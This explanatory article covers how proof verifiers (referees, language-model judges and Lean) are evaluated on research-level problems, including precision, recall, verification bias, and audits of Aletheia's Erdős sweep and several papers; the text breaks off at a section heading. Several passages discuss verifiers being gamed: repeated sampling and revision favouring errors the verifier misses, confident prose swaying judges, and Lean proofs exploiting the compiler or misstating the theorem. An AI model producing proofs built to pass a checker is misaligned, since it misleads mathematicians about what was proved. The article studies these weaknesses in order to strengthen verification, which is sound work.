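# Validating proof verifiers on research-level claims with no known answer

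## What a proof verifier does, and why open problems make it hard to test

A proof verifier judges whether a proposed mathematical proof is correct. It may be a human referee, a language model, a larger AI system that calls a language model many times, or a program such as Lean, which checks proofs written in a formal language. On problems with known answers, researchers can measure how often a verifier errs by giving it proofs that experts have already marked and counting the disagreements. An open problem has no accepted proof to compare with, and experts may need years to agree on one.

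The Riemann Hypothesis is a recent case. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, a claim closely tied to how the primes are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model, written in about 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

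Someone still has to decide how far to trust that verdict, and people have applied different standards. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that James Maynard of the University of Oxford put his certainty at 98 or 99%, while Alpöge conceded that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

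No figure exists for Lean's error rate on famous open problems, so the case for trusting the proof rests on the details of how it was checked. Several independently written checkers accepted it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an added assumption. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that two tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement for Mathlib well before Alpöge had a proof to fit to it. This is probably about as good as machine evidence gets, and most verifiers offer much less.

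### The kinds of verifier

A human referee reads a paper written in ordinary mathematical prose and returns a verdict, usually with a list of objections. Referees can follow arguments that no program can read, but their verdicts don't always settle disputes. Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023) recounts how Shinichi Mochizuki claimed in 2012 to have proved the abc conjecture, a major open question in number theory, in more than 500 pages of new definitions and notation. Years later, two mathematicians translated large parts of it into familiar terms and reported what one of them called a "serious, unfixable gap". Mochizuki answered that they had failed to understand his work. To measure those two referees' error rate, we would first have to decide who was right.

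A single language-model judge also reads prose. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each judge a problem and a candidate proof, and the judge returned a written critique and a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Someone must choose a cut-off to turn that score into a verdict. The researchers also tried reward models, which are networks trained to rate answer quality.

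A multi-step natural-language verifier runs many such checks, and how it combines them matters a lot. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reject a proof as soon as any one check reports an error. In their best version, the model reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, so *n* rounds make at most 2ⁿ − 1 checks. They tested this on 1,000 marked contest solutions with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The share of flawed proofs caught rose from about 66% (inferred from their combined score) to 82%, while the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 92% to 85%. A majority vote over repeated checks barely helped, presumably because most passes miss a subtle error and outvote the pass that found it.

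A proof assistant such as Lean takes a statement and a proof, both written in its own formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, and either accepts the proof or reports an error. The developers' claim on the Lean website that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness" is a little strong, because Lean has had bugs like any other software, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

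For a few open problems, a much simpler program can check a proposed solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems whose solution is a concrete object, such as a polynomial of degree 23 with a certain symmetry group. Nobody knows how to find such a polynomial, but a short program can test any candidate.

### One verdict, three questions

An argument can be valid without proving the statement people cared about, and it can prove that statement without the result being new. A verifier's verdict of "correct" is easily read as claiming all three.

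Suppose a list of open problems asks for a proof that, for every *n*, there are *n* points in the plane whose pairwise distances are all whole numbers. The person who posed the problem meant to require that no three points lie on a line, but forgot to include that condition.

One candidate proof puts the points at 0, 1, 2, …, *n* − 1 along a line. The argument is valid and settles the problem as listed, but not the intended problem. Another candidate takes *n* points on a circle whose mutual distances are all rational, and scales the circle up until every distance is a whole number. No line meets a circle more than twice, so this proves the intended statement. But the construction is old, so the problem should not have been listed as open. A third candidate uses an unpublished approach to the intended problem, but one of its steps is false.

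A verifier that checks only logic should accept the line and the circle and reject the third attempt. If its user then announces that two open problems have been solved, both claims are wrong even though the verifier made no mistake. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) treated these questions separately when they ran an AI system on 700 of Paul Erdős's problems. They stress that formal verification cannot settle what a problem's author intended or whether a solution is already in the literature.

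Different verifiers can check different aspects of the same proof. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, exists in the strict mathematical sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists said it was satisfied after checking that the Lean code corresponded to the problem. The physicists said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page prose proof. Lean was used to check the logic of the formal proof and the physicists checked its statement, but neither check covered the prose proof.

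In September, OpenAI released a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument. A verifier's verdict applies only to the exact text it received, so a verdict on the Lean code doesn't establish whether the paper's proof is correct.

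### Measuring errors where the answers are known

To test a verifier, researchers collect candidate proofs whose correctness they already know and sort the verdicts into four groups, according to whether the proof is correct and whether the verifier accepted it. The example below uses invented numbers for 200 candidates.

| | Correct proofs | Flawed proofs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 108 | 8 | 116 |
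| Verifier rejects | 12 | 72 | 84 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The 8 flawed proofs that the verifier accepted are false acceptances, and the 12 correct proofs that it rejected are false rejections. Precision is the share of accepted proofs that are correct, 108 out of 116, or 93%. Recall is the share of correct proofs that the verifier accepts, 108 out of 120, or 90%. The base rate is the share of all candidates that are correct, 120 out of 200, or 60%. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed proofs that the verifier accepts, 8 out of 80, or 10%. Anyone filling in such a table has to define "correct" first, because a verifier can be good at judging whether a proof is valid but bad at judging whether it proves the intended statement.

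The labels come from reference proofs or from human markers. Huang and colleagues used solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which markers had graded out of 7, and counted only full marks as correct. They also used 200 recent contest problems with solutions by strong AI models. Recall was nearly the same for weak and strong models. The models differed in how many flawed proofs they caught, so a verifier's skill lies mostly in finding errors, and a high recall by itself means little. (A verifier that accepts everything has perfect recall.)

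Even here, the "known" answers can be wrong. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but the markers had accepted. In 9 of them GPT-5 had found a critical error that the markers had missed, in 9 more the fault was minor, and in 2 the objection was nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. GPT-5 was evidently better than its score. But the review covered only rejections, so flawed proofs that both the markers and the model had accepted would still have counted as successes.

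Programs that check a concrete object need testing too. Epoch AI has AI systems attempt solved "warm-up" versions of its open problems, which helps to test both the systems and the checking programs. These attempts can expose ordinary bugs, but they are less likely to reveal that a program will accept an unforeseen object that misses the point of the real problem, a risk that Epoch AI lists.

### Why the score may not carry over

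One reason is that open problems often call for unfamiliar mathematics. Son and colleagues found that language-model judges are worse at separating correct from incorrect solutions on problems that the underlying model usually fails to solve. Their problems all had answers written by the people who posed them, so the finding is direct evidence only about hard problems. It suggests that judges may also do worse on open problems, since the underlying model has not solved those either.

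Human referees have a similar problem. Mathematicians believe that the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript from OpenAI's model is technically correct, but Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that "the paper is not written for humans" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). A referee's record on papers in a familiar style is a poor guide to how well the same referee will check this one.

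Open problems affect the Lean kernel least, because it applies the same rules to every theorem. The harder step is formalizing the mathematics so that the kernel can check it. Epoch AI decided against Lean when it launched its open problems, partly because many fields lacked formal foundations to build on. The Riemann proof depends directly only on Mathlib, which suggests that this obstacle is smaller than it looked, at least for people with an AI system that can write 17 million lines of code.

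A lower base rate does its damage even if the verifier performs exactly as well as it did in the test. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false acceptance rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

People who build test sets choose *b*. Son and colleagues, for example, gave each problem four correct and five incorrect AI-written solutions, so *b* is 44% for that pool. Correct arguments are rarer in research. They cite one project in which about 80% of ChatGPT's arguments were wrong. At a base rate of 20%, the precision of the invented verifier from the table (*r* = 90%, *f* = 10%) drops from 93% to 69%. If only 1 candidate in 100 is correct, which seems realistic or even optimistic for a famous problem, precision falls to 8%, because out of 1,000 candidates the verifier accepts 9 correct proofs and 99 flawed ones.

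To reach 90% precision at that base rate, the verifier would have to cut its false acceptance rate from 10% to about 0.1%. Even if it made no false acceptances in testing, a tester would need roughly 3,000 flawed proofs to be 95% confident that its true rate was below 0.1%. Both marked contest sets that Huang and colleagues used are smaller than that.

The flawed proofs in a test set contain whatever errors the solvers happened to make, whereas a flawed proof of an open problem has usually passed some filter before it reaches a verifier's user. Suppose an AI system writes 20 flawed proofs and the verifier accepts each with probability 10%, independently. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and the user sees the accepted proof. Real attempts resemble one another, so the exact figure would differ, but more attempts still give more chances to produce an error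 that the verifier can't detect. Son and colleagues report that style and authoritative-sounding statements sway language-model judges, so choosing the proofs that such a judge accepts may partly select for confident prose.

Proof assistants face this pressure too, in a different place. In a discussion on Lean Zulip (2025), the chat forum for Lean's users, Violeta Hernández distinguished a proof that exploits the compiler to derive a falsehood from one whose theorem statement "isn't even the correct one". Checking a proof with more kernels helps against exploits but not against a wrong statement, since every kernel will accept a valid proof of it.

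When a problem has no known answer, researchers have to judge a verifier by other evidence. Experts can audit the proofs it accepted and, if time allows, some it rejected. Researchers can test it on unpublished results or on sound proofs with planted errors. They can check whether separate verifiers agree, and whether a candidate proof helps anyone solve related problems. A panel of referees can judge the same proof. If the proof is in Lean, someone can check that its formal statement is the one mathematicians meant. A literature search may find an older solution. Researchers can also record a verdict with its date and score it once mathematicians reach a consensus.

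## What can be learned when only the accepted proofs are checked

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI system, Aletheia, on the 700 problems of Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom's public database still listed as open. Feng and colleagues had too few experts to read 700 proofs, so mathematicians graded only those that Aletheia's own verifier had accepted. This measured the verifier's precision, but its recall is unknown because the team reports no check of the proofs it rejected.

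### The Aletheia sweep

Aletheia works entirely in prose. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, all of which run on Google's Gemini model. A generator writes a candidate proof, a verifier judges it and a reviser repairs it. This repeats until the verifier approves a proof or the system reaches a preset limit on attempts. The developers made verification a separate step because they had noticed that this let the model recognise flaws it had overlooked while writing. They guess that one reason it overlooks them is that a long train of thought makes a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

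Aletheia ran on the 700 problems between 2 and 9 December and returned 212 potentially correct responses. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, read these first to narrow them down quickly, accepting that their judgments might be noisier as a result. By about 21 December, 27 candidates remained. Specialists vetted these carefully and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

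The team gave 200 of the 212 responses a definite mark. Of these, 137 had fundamental flaws and 63 were technically correct, which means valid under some reading of the problem. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős intended, and the other 50 relied on a different reading. The remaining 12 responses were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended.

The verifier's precision therefore depends on the standard. The last column shows the range for each figure if all 12 ambiguous responses are wrong or all 12 are right.

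| Standard | Correct responses | Precision among the 200 | Range with the 12 ambiguous ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid under some reading | 63 | 31.5% | 30% to 35% |
| Solves the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% | 6% to 12% |

The higher figure is the fair one for a verifier whose job is to check logic. For someone who wants Erdős problems solved, the relevant figure is the lower one, which still includes nine problems whose solutions were already in the literature.

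The marks behind these percentages are somewhat uncertain. Only 27 candidates went to the specialists, but 63 were marked technically correct, so at least 36 of those marks presumably came from the first readers. Wrongly rejecting a correct proof matters more than wrongly accepting a flawed one, and any correct proof that a non-specialist rejected is now counted among the 137 flawed ones. The first readers acted as a second verifier, and their rejections, like those of the original verifier, went largely unchecked.

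The team also accepted proofs with small errors. On Erdős-652, a question about distances between points in the plane, Aletheia cited a 1992 theorem that the team could not find. The exponents it gave differ from those in a similar 1998 theorem. The argument still worked after the correction, so the team counted it as correct. On Erdős-1051, five mathematicians split four to one over whether the original output was rigorous enough.

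Two more of the 13, Erdős-654 and Erdős-1040, came from responses that answered one question correctly and another wrongly. The team kept only the correct parts, which is reasonable if the aim is to collect new mathematics, but the verifier had passed the wrong parts too. If the whole response had to be right, there would be at most 11 successes, or 5.5%.

### The 488 problems with no accepted proof

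Computing recall requires the number of correct proofs that the verifier rejected. For the other 488 problems, Feng and colleagues report only that no result was labeled potentially correct. They don't say whether each problem had a candidate proof.

The verifier can only reject a proof that the generator has written, so Aletheia probably left rejected drafts on most of the 488 problems, perhaps many on each. But a run can also end with nothing to mark. When the developers later tried Aletheia on First Proof, a set of ten research problems with unpublished solutions, it gave no answer to four of them. Feng and colleagues explain in the companion paper that in such cases it either reported "No solution found" or returned no output within the time limit. Runs in the Erdős sweep may have ended in both ways.

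An empty result can mean that Aletheia never wrote a correct proof, or that it wrote one and the verifier rejected it. Only the second case lowers the verifier's recall, but someone who sees only the empty result can't tell which case occurred.

At least some of the problems Aletheia missed could be solved with AI models available at the time. Feng and colleagues list six Erdős problems (205, 281, 401, 543, 728 and 729) that other people solved with AI systems after the team's first evaluations. None of Aletheia's 13 correct solutions is for any of these six. Its generator may have failed on all six, or its verifier may have discarded a correct draft for one or two. Someone would have to mark the drafts to find out.

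It also matters whether we count false rejections by proof or by problem. Suppose the verifier rejects a correct draft, the reviser rewrites it, and the verifier accepts the new version. That is a false rejection, but the user loses only computing time. A developer trying to improve the verifier should count every draft, while a mathematician who wants to know how many solutions Aletheia discarded should count only the problems where the verifier accepted no correct version.

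### Why different verifiers can leave the same accepted pile

Bayes' rule connects the precision that the team measured to the error rates that it could not measure:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{correct})\;P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{accepted})}$$

The precision formula given earlier is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *r* is recall, *b* is the base rate and *f* is the false acceptance rate. The denominator includes *f*(1 − *b*) because the verifier accepts flawed proofs as well as correct ones.

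The invented verifier from earlier has a recall of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 10%. At a base rate of 5%, 50 of 1,000 candidate proofs are correct. The verifier accepts 45 of them and 95 of the 950 flawed proofs, so its precision is 45 out of 140, or about 32%.

That is almost exactly the 31.5% from the Aletheia sweep, but the match is a coincidence. The invented error rates can't be Aletheia's, because the invented verifier accepts 14% of the proofs it checks, whereas Aletheia returned a response to 30% of the problems.

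The formula can't recover Aletheia's error rates from its results unless we assume a value for the verifier's recall. If we assume that each problem produced exactly one candidate proof and set aside the 12 ambiguous responses, 688 candidates remain, of which the verifier accepted 63 correct and 137 flawed ones. Any recall we choose then determines everything else.

| Assumed recall | Correct proofs among the 688 | Base rate | False acceptance rate |
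|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63 | 9% | 22% |
| 50% | 126 | 18% | 24% |
| 25% | 252 | 37% | 31% |

The verifiers described in the rows would all have sent the mathematicians the same 200 responses, so checking the accepted proofs more carefully can't distinguish between them. It does show that the false acceptance rate is at least 22% on these assumptions, because at most 625 of the 688 candidates were flawed. This lower bound would be smaller per draft if the verifier rejected several flawed drafts per problem, and larger if many of the 488 runs produced no finished proof.

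Outside evidence on the base rate of AI success makes some rows less plausible. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which writes its proofs in Lean, resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, or 2.5%. Terence Tao, who set up a public wiki of AI results on these problems, puts AI's success rate at one to two percent, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. The average rate is lower on harder problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models $300 per problem to try to solve 68 open problems that Bloom had picked for interest and difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero.

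These are success rates of particular systems on whole problems, so they don't directly give the share of drafts that are correct. Aletheia's own 13 out of 700 is an even weaker guide. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that it isn't a proof-success rate, because the 13 include answers found in the literature and the 700 were never independently confirmed to be open. Still, all these figures suggest that correct solutions to the intended problems are rare, probably a few percent of attempts at most.

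Feng and colleagues published how many problems they tried. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that most announcements of AI mathematics are "a numerator without a denominator", since failures go unreported. OpenAI has since provided a denominator for a much larger sweep. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that the company released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. But about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, so even the sweep's precision can't be calculated until they are checked.

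### Auditing the rejected proofs

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles whether a man has the disease, only if his PSA level exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. They therefore know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

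A researcher who uses only the men with biopsies gets a distorted answer. Nearly all of those men tested positive, so the test seems to catch nearly every cancer and to clear almost no healthy men. Aletheia's verifier had accepted all 200 responses with a definite mark, correct and flawed alike, so the same calculation would give an apparent recall of 100% and an apparent false acceptance rate of 100%. Neither figure measures the verifier's accuracy, because only accepted proofs were checked.

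The mistake is easy to make. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 in which 26% had unrecognised verification bias. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction that medical researchers still use. In many studies, a few patients with negative results get the definitive test anyway. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how the method uses the share of those patients who turn out to have the disease to estimate how many of the unchecked patients have it. Researchers can then fill in the missing cells of the table and compute recall (which doctors call sensitivity) as usual.

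The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the decision to check someone does not depend on whether that person is ill. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* calls this assumption missing at random. If doctors order extra tests for the patients who look sick, illness will be more common among the checked patients with negative results than among all patients with negative results.

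The correction can't be made for Aletheia because the team reports no checked sample of rejected proofs to extrapolate from. Someone would have to check a random sample of them, since a mathematician who picked the promising ones would overestimate the share of rejected proofs that are correct.

Suppose auditors draw 60 of the 488 rejected proofs at random and find that none is correct. If a share *q* of the whole pile were correct, the chance of drawing 60 flawed proofs in a row would be about (1 − *q*)⁶⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *q* reaches 4.9%, so with 95% confidence at most 4.9% of the rejected proofs are correct, or some 24 of them. The verifier would then have accepted 63 out of at most 87 correct proofs, which puts its recall at 72% or more. (An exact calculation, which allows for drawing without replacement, gives 22 proofs and 74%.)

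Several assumptions go into that figure:

- Each of the 488 problems left exactly one finished proof to audit, which may well be false.
- The auditors recognise a correct proof when they see one. If they overlook one in five, the limit rises to about 30 missed proofs and recall could be as low as 68%.
- They forgive the same small errors that the team forgave in the accepted proofs.
- The count of 63 is right, and the 12 ambiguous responses can be ignored.

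The audit is much less informative about solutions to the intended problems. The verifier accepted only 13 of these, and all 24 of the possibly missed proofs might also be such solutions. Its recall by the standard mathematicians care about could therefore be as low as 13 out of 37, or 35%, even after an audit that found nothing wrong.

Estimates from small audits are also unstable. If one of the 60 audited proofs turns out to be correct, it represents about eight correct proofs in the full set, and the best estimate of recall drops from 100% to 89%. A second correct proof lowers it to 79%. The simulation study on PSA testing found a related weakness in medicine, where the available corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

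A larger audit narrows the range only slowly. To show that recall is at least 90%, auditors would have to read about 150 rejected proofs and find no correct one. That would take a lot of expert time for proofs that are almost certainly mostly wrong, though the first readers in the Aletheia project got through 212 responses in under two weeks.

If the verifier gives scores as well as verdicts, auditors can save effort by sampling more heavily from the rejected proofs with high scores, which are more likely to be correct, and weighting each sampled proof to correct for its chance of selection. They still need to read some low-scoring proofs, because a verifier with a serious blind spot may give a correct but unusual proof a very low score.

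*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) audited rejected proofs as well as accepted ones, but only for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its verifier, a panel of two versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model, grades each proof 16 times without a reference proof and accepts it only if all 16 grades are full marks. A jury of three AI models from other companies marked 300 proofs, comprising the 25 that the panel had accepted and 275 that it had rejected, spread across the range of verifier scores. The researchers treated the jury's verdicts as correct.

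The jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs the panel accepted, a precision of 92%. But the panel also rejected 81% of the proofs in the sample that the jury considered correct, which by these figures is roughly 100 proofs. An audit of the accepted proofs alone would have made the panel look good because it would have missed these rejections.

This was partly by design. When the panel accepts a flawed proof, the search on that problem ends and no later stage writes new candidates. When it rejects a correct one, the proof stays in the pool, and the system can still refine it or submit it at the end. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) argues that, in general, a verifier can safely miss some correct solutions when the generator supplies plenty of them. That assumption seems doubtful on an open problem, because there may be only one correct draft, and nobody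 will know if the verifier discards it.

A looser rule did not fix the problem. When the researchers required full marks from only 14 of the 16 judgments, the panel rejected 59% of the correct proofs instead of 81%, but its false acceptance rate rose from about 1% to 17%. The looser rule accepted roughly one more flawed proof for each additional correct proof.

Moshkov and colleagues warn that their sample overrepresents difficult, high-scoring proofs, so its error rates do not describe the full pool. These rates are still far better than none. A similar audit of a research-level verifier would need mathematicians to replace the AI jury, or at least to check part of its work.

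### Selection by the verifier's own score

AI systems that work on hard problems usually write many proofs and submit the first one the verifier accepts, or the one it scores highest. This changes what precision measures, because the share of flawed proofs among those the verifier accepts can rise steeply even if its error rates on individual proofs stay the same.

Suppose an AI system attempts 100 open problems. On 10 of them, each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct. On the other 90, every attempt is flawed. The verifier has a recall of 90% and a false acceptance rate of only 1%, and it judges each attempt independently. The system stops working on a problem as soon as the verifier accepts a proof.

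| Maximum attempts per problem | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 83% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 53% |
| 100 | 9.9 | 57.2 | 15% |

By the tenth attempt, the system has found nearly all the solutions it will ever find. Further attempts go almost entirely to problems it can't solve, where any accepted proof is wrong. The verifier catches 99 out of every 100 flawed proofs, but the system submits so many that 85% of the accepted proofs could be wrong. Users who check only the accepted proofs might then mistakenly conclude that the verifier is terrible.

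More attempts at a single problem can't raise the success rate above a fixed limit. That limit is the chance that the first accepted proof is correct, given by the precision formula with the base rate replaced by *p*, the probability that each attempt is correct. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct, the limit for the verifier in the example is about 8%.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that, with selection from *N* attempts per problem, false acceptances lower the chance of ending up with a correct answer by at most *N* times the average false acceptance rate. Selection is therefore fairly safe when this product is small. At a rate of 1%, the loss is at most five percentage points with five attempts, but with 100 attempts the bound is 100 percentage points, so it is uninformative.

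*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the loss on 512 school-level word problems with known answers. A small language model generated 32 responses to each problem, and a verifier picked one. With a perfect verifier, the chosen answer was correct 77% of the time. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random reduced this to 53%, and flipping 30% reduced it to 29%. Without a verifier, the chosen answer was correct about 21% of the time.

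Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the effect on precision more directly. They grouped mathematical reasoning tasks by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier passed one. Human experts then re-marked a random sample of the passed responses. Of the sampled responses, 28% were wrong where the first pass came within two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. These were not research proofs, and part of the rise reflects the harder problems in the later groups, but selection lowers precision on open problems in the same way.

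The invented example is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the verifier makes mistakes at random. Real verifiers have blind spots, kinds of error they repeatedly miss. Suppose that one flawed proof in 50 contains such an error and gets a perfect score, while correct proofs usually lose a mark for a terse step. Then 100 flawed attempts at a problem have an 87% chance of including at least one with a perfect score. If the system also writes a correct proof, the flawed one will usually outrank it. Choosing the highest-scoring proof therefore selects for proofs whose errors the verifier misses.

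Asking the same verifier again has limited value because repeated judgments of one proof are not independent. Among their 25 accepted proofs, Moshkov and colleagues found one that relied on an invalid symmetry argument and whose conclusion was refuted by an explicit counterexample. The jury gave it zero. All 16 judgments in the panel had given it full marks, as did eight more from a third version of the model, so requiring unanimity would not have excluded it.

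Judges from other companies caught that error, but they too can share the verifier's blind spots. When Moshkov and colleagues entered their system in the 2026 Olympiad, its own verifier and the outside jury both gave the submitted proofs about 32 points out of 42, while the official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which the graders had awarded one point each. Rao and colleagues saw a larger gap. Among the passed responses in the group that had needed five to eight attempts, human experts found 49% to be wrong, while one language-model judge found 24% and another found 13%. An audit that relies on language models alone may therefore badly underestimate false acceptances.

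Aletheia's loop tests its verifier harder than plain repeated sampling does, because the reviser rewrites a rejected proof and submits it again. A revised proof can pass because the error is gone or because the new wording makes it harder to spot. The 31.5% is therefore the precision of the loop's output, and the same verifier might be more precise on proofs that had not been revised to pass it.

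Aletheia did much better on easier material. The companion paper reports that it answered 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems with 96% accuracy, and fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises with accuracy above 82%. Having fewer correct proofs and more rounds of revision would both lower precision on the Erdős problems, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. It is also biased against the Erdős sweep, which used an older and substantially weaker model.

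Developers could separate the two effects without much extra work. If they recorded how many drafts the verifier had checked before it accepted each proof, auditors could report precision for first drafts and for tenth drafts of the same problems. Developers could also keep the rejected drafts so that someone can sample them at random later.

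## Test sets made from unpublished results and planted errors

Auditing rejected proofs is slow because mathematicians have to read them after the verifier has judged them. Testing the verifier on proofs that someone has already marked is quicker, but nobody can mark proofs of an open problem with much confidence. The nearest substitute for an open problem is a result that its author has proved but not yet published. The author can judge any candidate proof, and the verifier can't have seen the solution in training or find it online.

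First Proof is the set of ten questions on which Google DeepMind tried Aletheia. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) describes the questions as lemmas from ongoing research projects. The mathematicians who posed them graded the AI systems' answers.

A question drawn from an unpublished result resembles an open problem because it uses specialised definitions and has no published solution to copy. The flawed proofs are also realistic, because AI systems produced them while trying to answer the question. But the author already knows the answer, and at least one specialist understands the methods behind it. A proof of a famous conjecture might rest on ideas that no referee knows well, so even experts could have more trouble finding its errors. The question also becomes an ordinary solved problem once the author publishes the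 answer.

### Checking a proof step by step

A language model that judges a whole proof at once can miss an error because the text around it looks plausible. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, has the model rewrite each step in more detail instead, and treats a failure to do so as a sign of a gap. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model splits the proof into small deductions and marks each one "open".
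2. It picks the most critical open step and writes a longer derivation, which must reach the same conclusion by the same route. It may not substitute a different argument.
3. It lists every fact the derivation uses, under three headings: facts from the proof itself, facts from outside literature, and routine background such as arithmetic. For each outside fact it must give the exact statement, a proof or precise source, and a reason why the fact applies.
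4. It marks the step "verified" if the derivation is complete and every outside fact has support. It marks the step "flawed" only if it can name a false statement or an invalid inference. Otherwise the step stays open, and the model may split it further.
5. If it marks a step as flawed, it investigates the objection again. An objection that concerns only wording or a standard convention sends the step back to "open".

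For example, the usual proof that √2 is irrational infers that an integer *a* is even because *a*² is even. The proof supplies the facts that *a* is an integer and that *a*² is even. The outside fact is that any integer with an even square is even. Together these facts imply that *a* is even, so the model can mark the step as verified.

The system accepts a proof only when every step is verified. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, or if five attempts in a row make no progress. A true step that the model can't justify therefore counts against the proof. This is deliberate, because Sun cares more about avoiding false acceptances than false rejections. The same model writes the derivation, assesses the sources and marks the step, and no separate program checks that it follows the rules.

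### The test on 21 proofs

Sun collected 21 AI-written proofs of First Proof questions on which experts had reached a clear verdict. Eleven were valid, nine of them by Aletheia and two by OpenAI. Of the ten invalid proofs, eight came from the models that First Proof's organisers had tested, one from Aletheia and one from OpenAI. All four methods in the comparison used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and judged every proof three times. A method got credit for an invalid proof only if it rejected the proof and identified a step that was actually wrong. The table gives averages over the three runs.

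| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt about the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| One strict prompt to read it sentence by sentence | 7.3 | 8 |
| Separate check of each small step | 9 | 9 |
| Step-level method with sources traced | 8 | 10 |

Ordinary prompting caught about 8 of the 10 invalid proofs, and the step-level method, which traces sources, caught all 10. But that method and a simpler one that only checks each small step separately both judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. Tracing the sources caught one more invalid proof but misjudged one more valid proof.

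The step-level method rejected one flawed proof that all three simpler methods accepted, an Aletheia proof labelled 7A. The proof uses the Euler characteristic, a number that summarises the shape of a space. If one space covers another *k* times, its Euler characteristic is *k* times as large. This rule holds for finite complexes, but the proof asserts it for infinite ones as well. The step-level method requires a source for the rule, which is a sensible defence against false lemmas stated confidently.

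Sun later cut 7A down to its first argument, added an assumption that the question had left unstated, and ran the method ten more times. The method accepted the flawed proof in one of those runs. Some of its rejections gave a poor reason: that the step contradicted earlier facts, even though it was part of a proof by contradiction, where contradictions are supposed to appear.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, gave the right verdict on all 21 proofs when Sun asked it only to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that Google had trained it, directly or indirectly, on public First Proof material, since the solutions and expert comments were online by then. That is plausible, but GPT-5.4 might have had the same advantage. Sun discarded any run whose log mentioned First Proof, but a log doesn't reveal everything a model learned in training. If leakage explains Gemini's score, it may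 also have inflated the other scores; otherwise, a one-line prompt works as well as the elaborate method.

### A false rejection caused by an unstated convention

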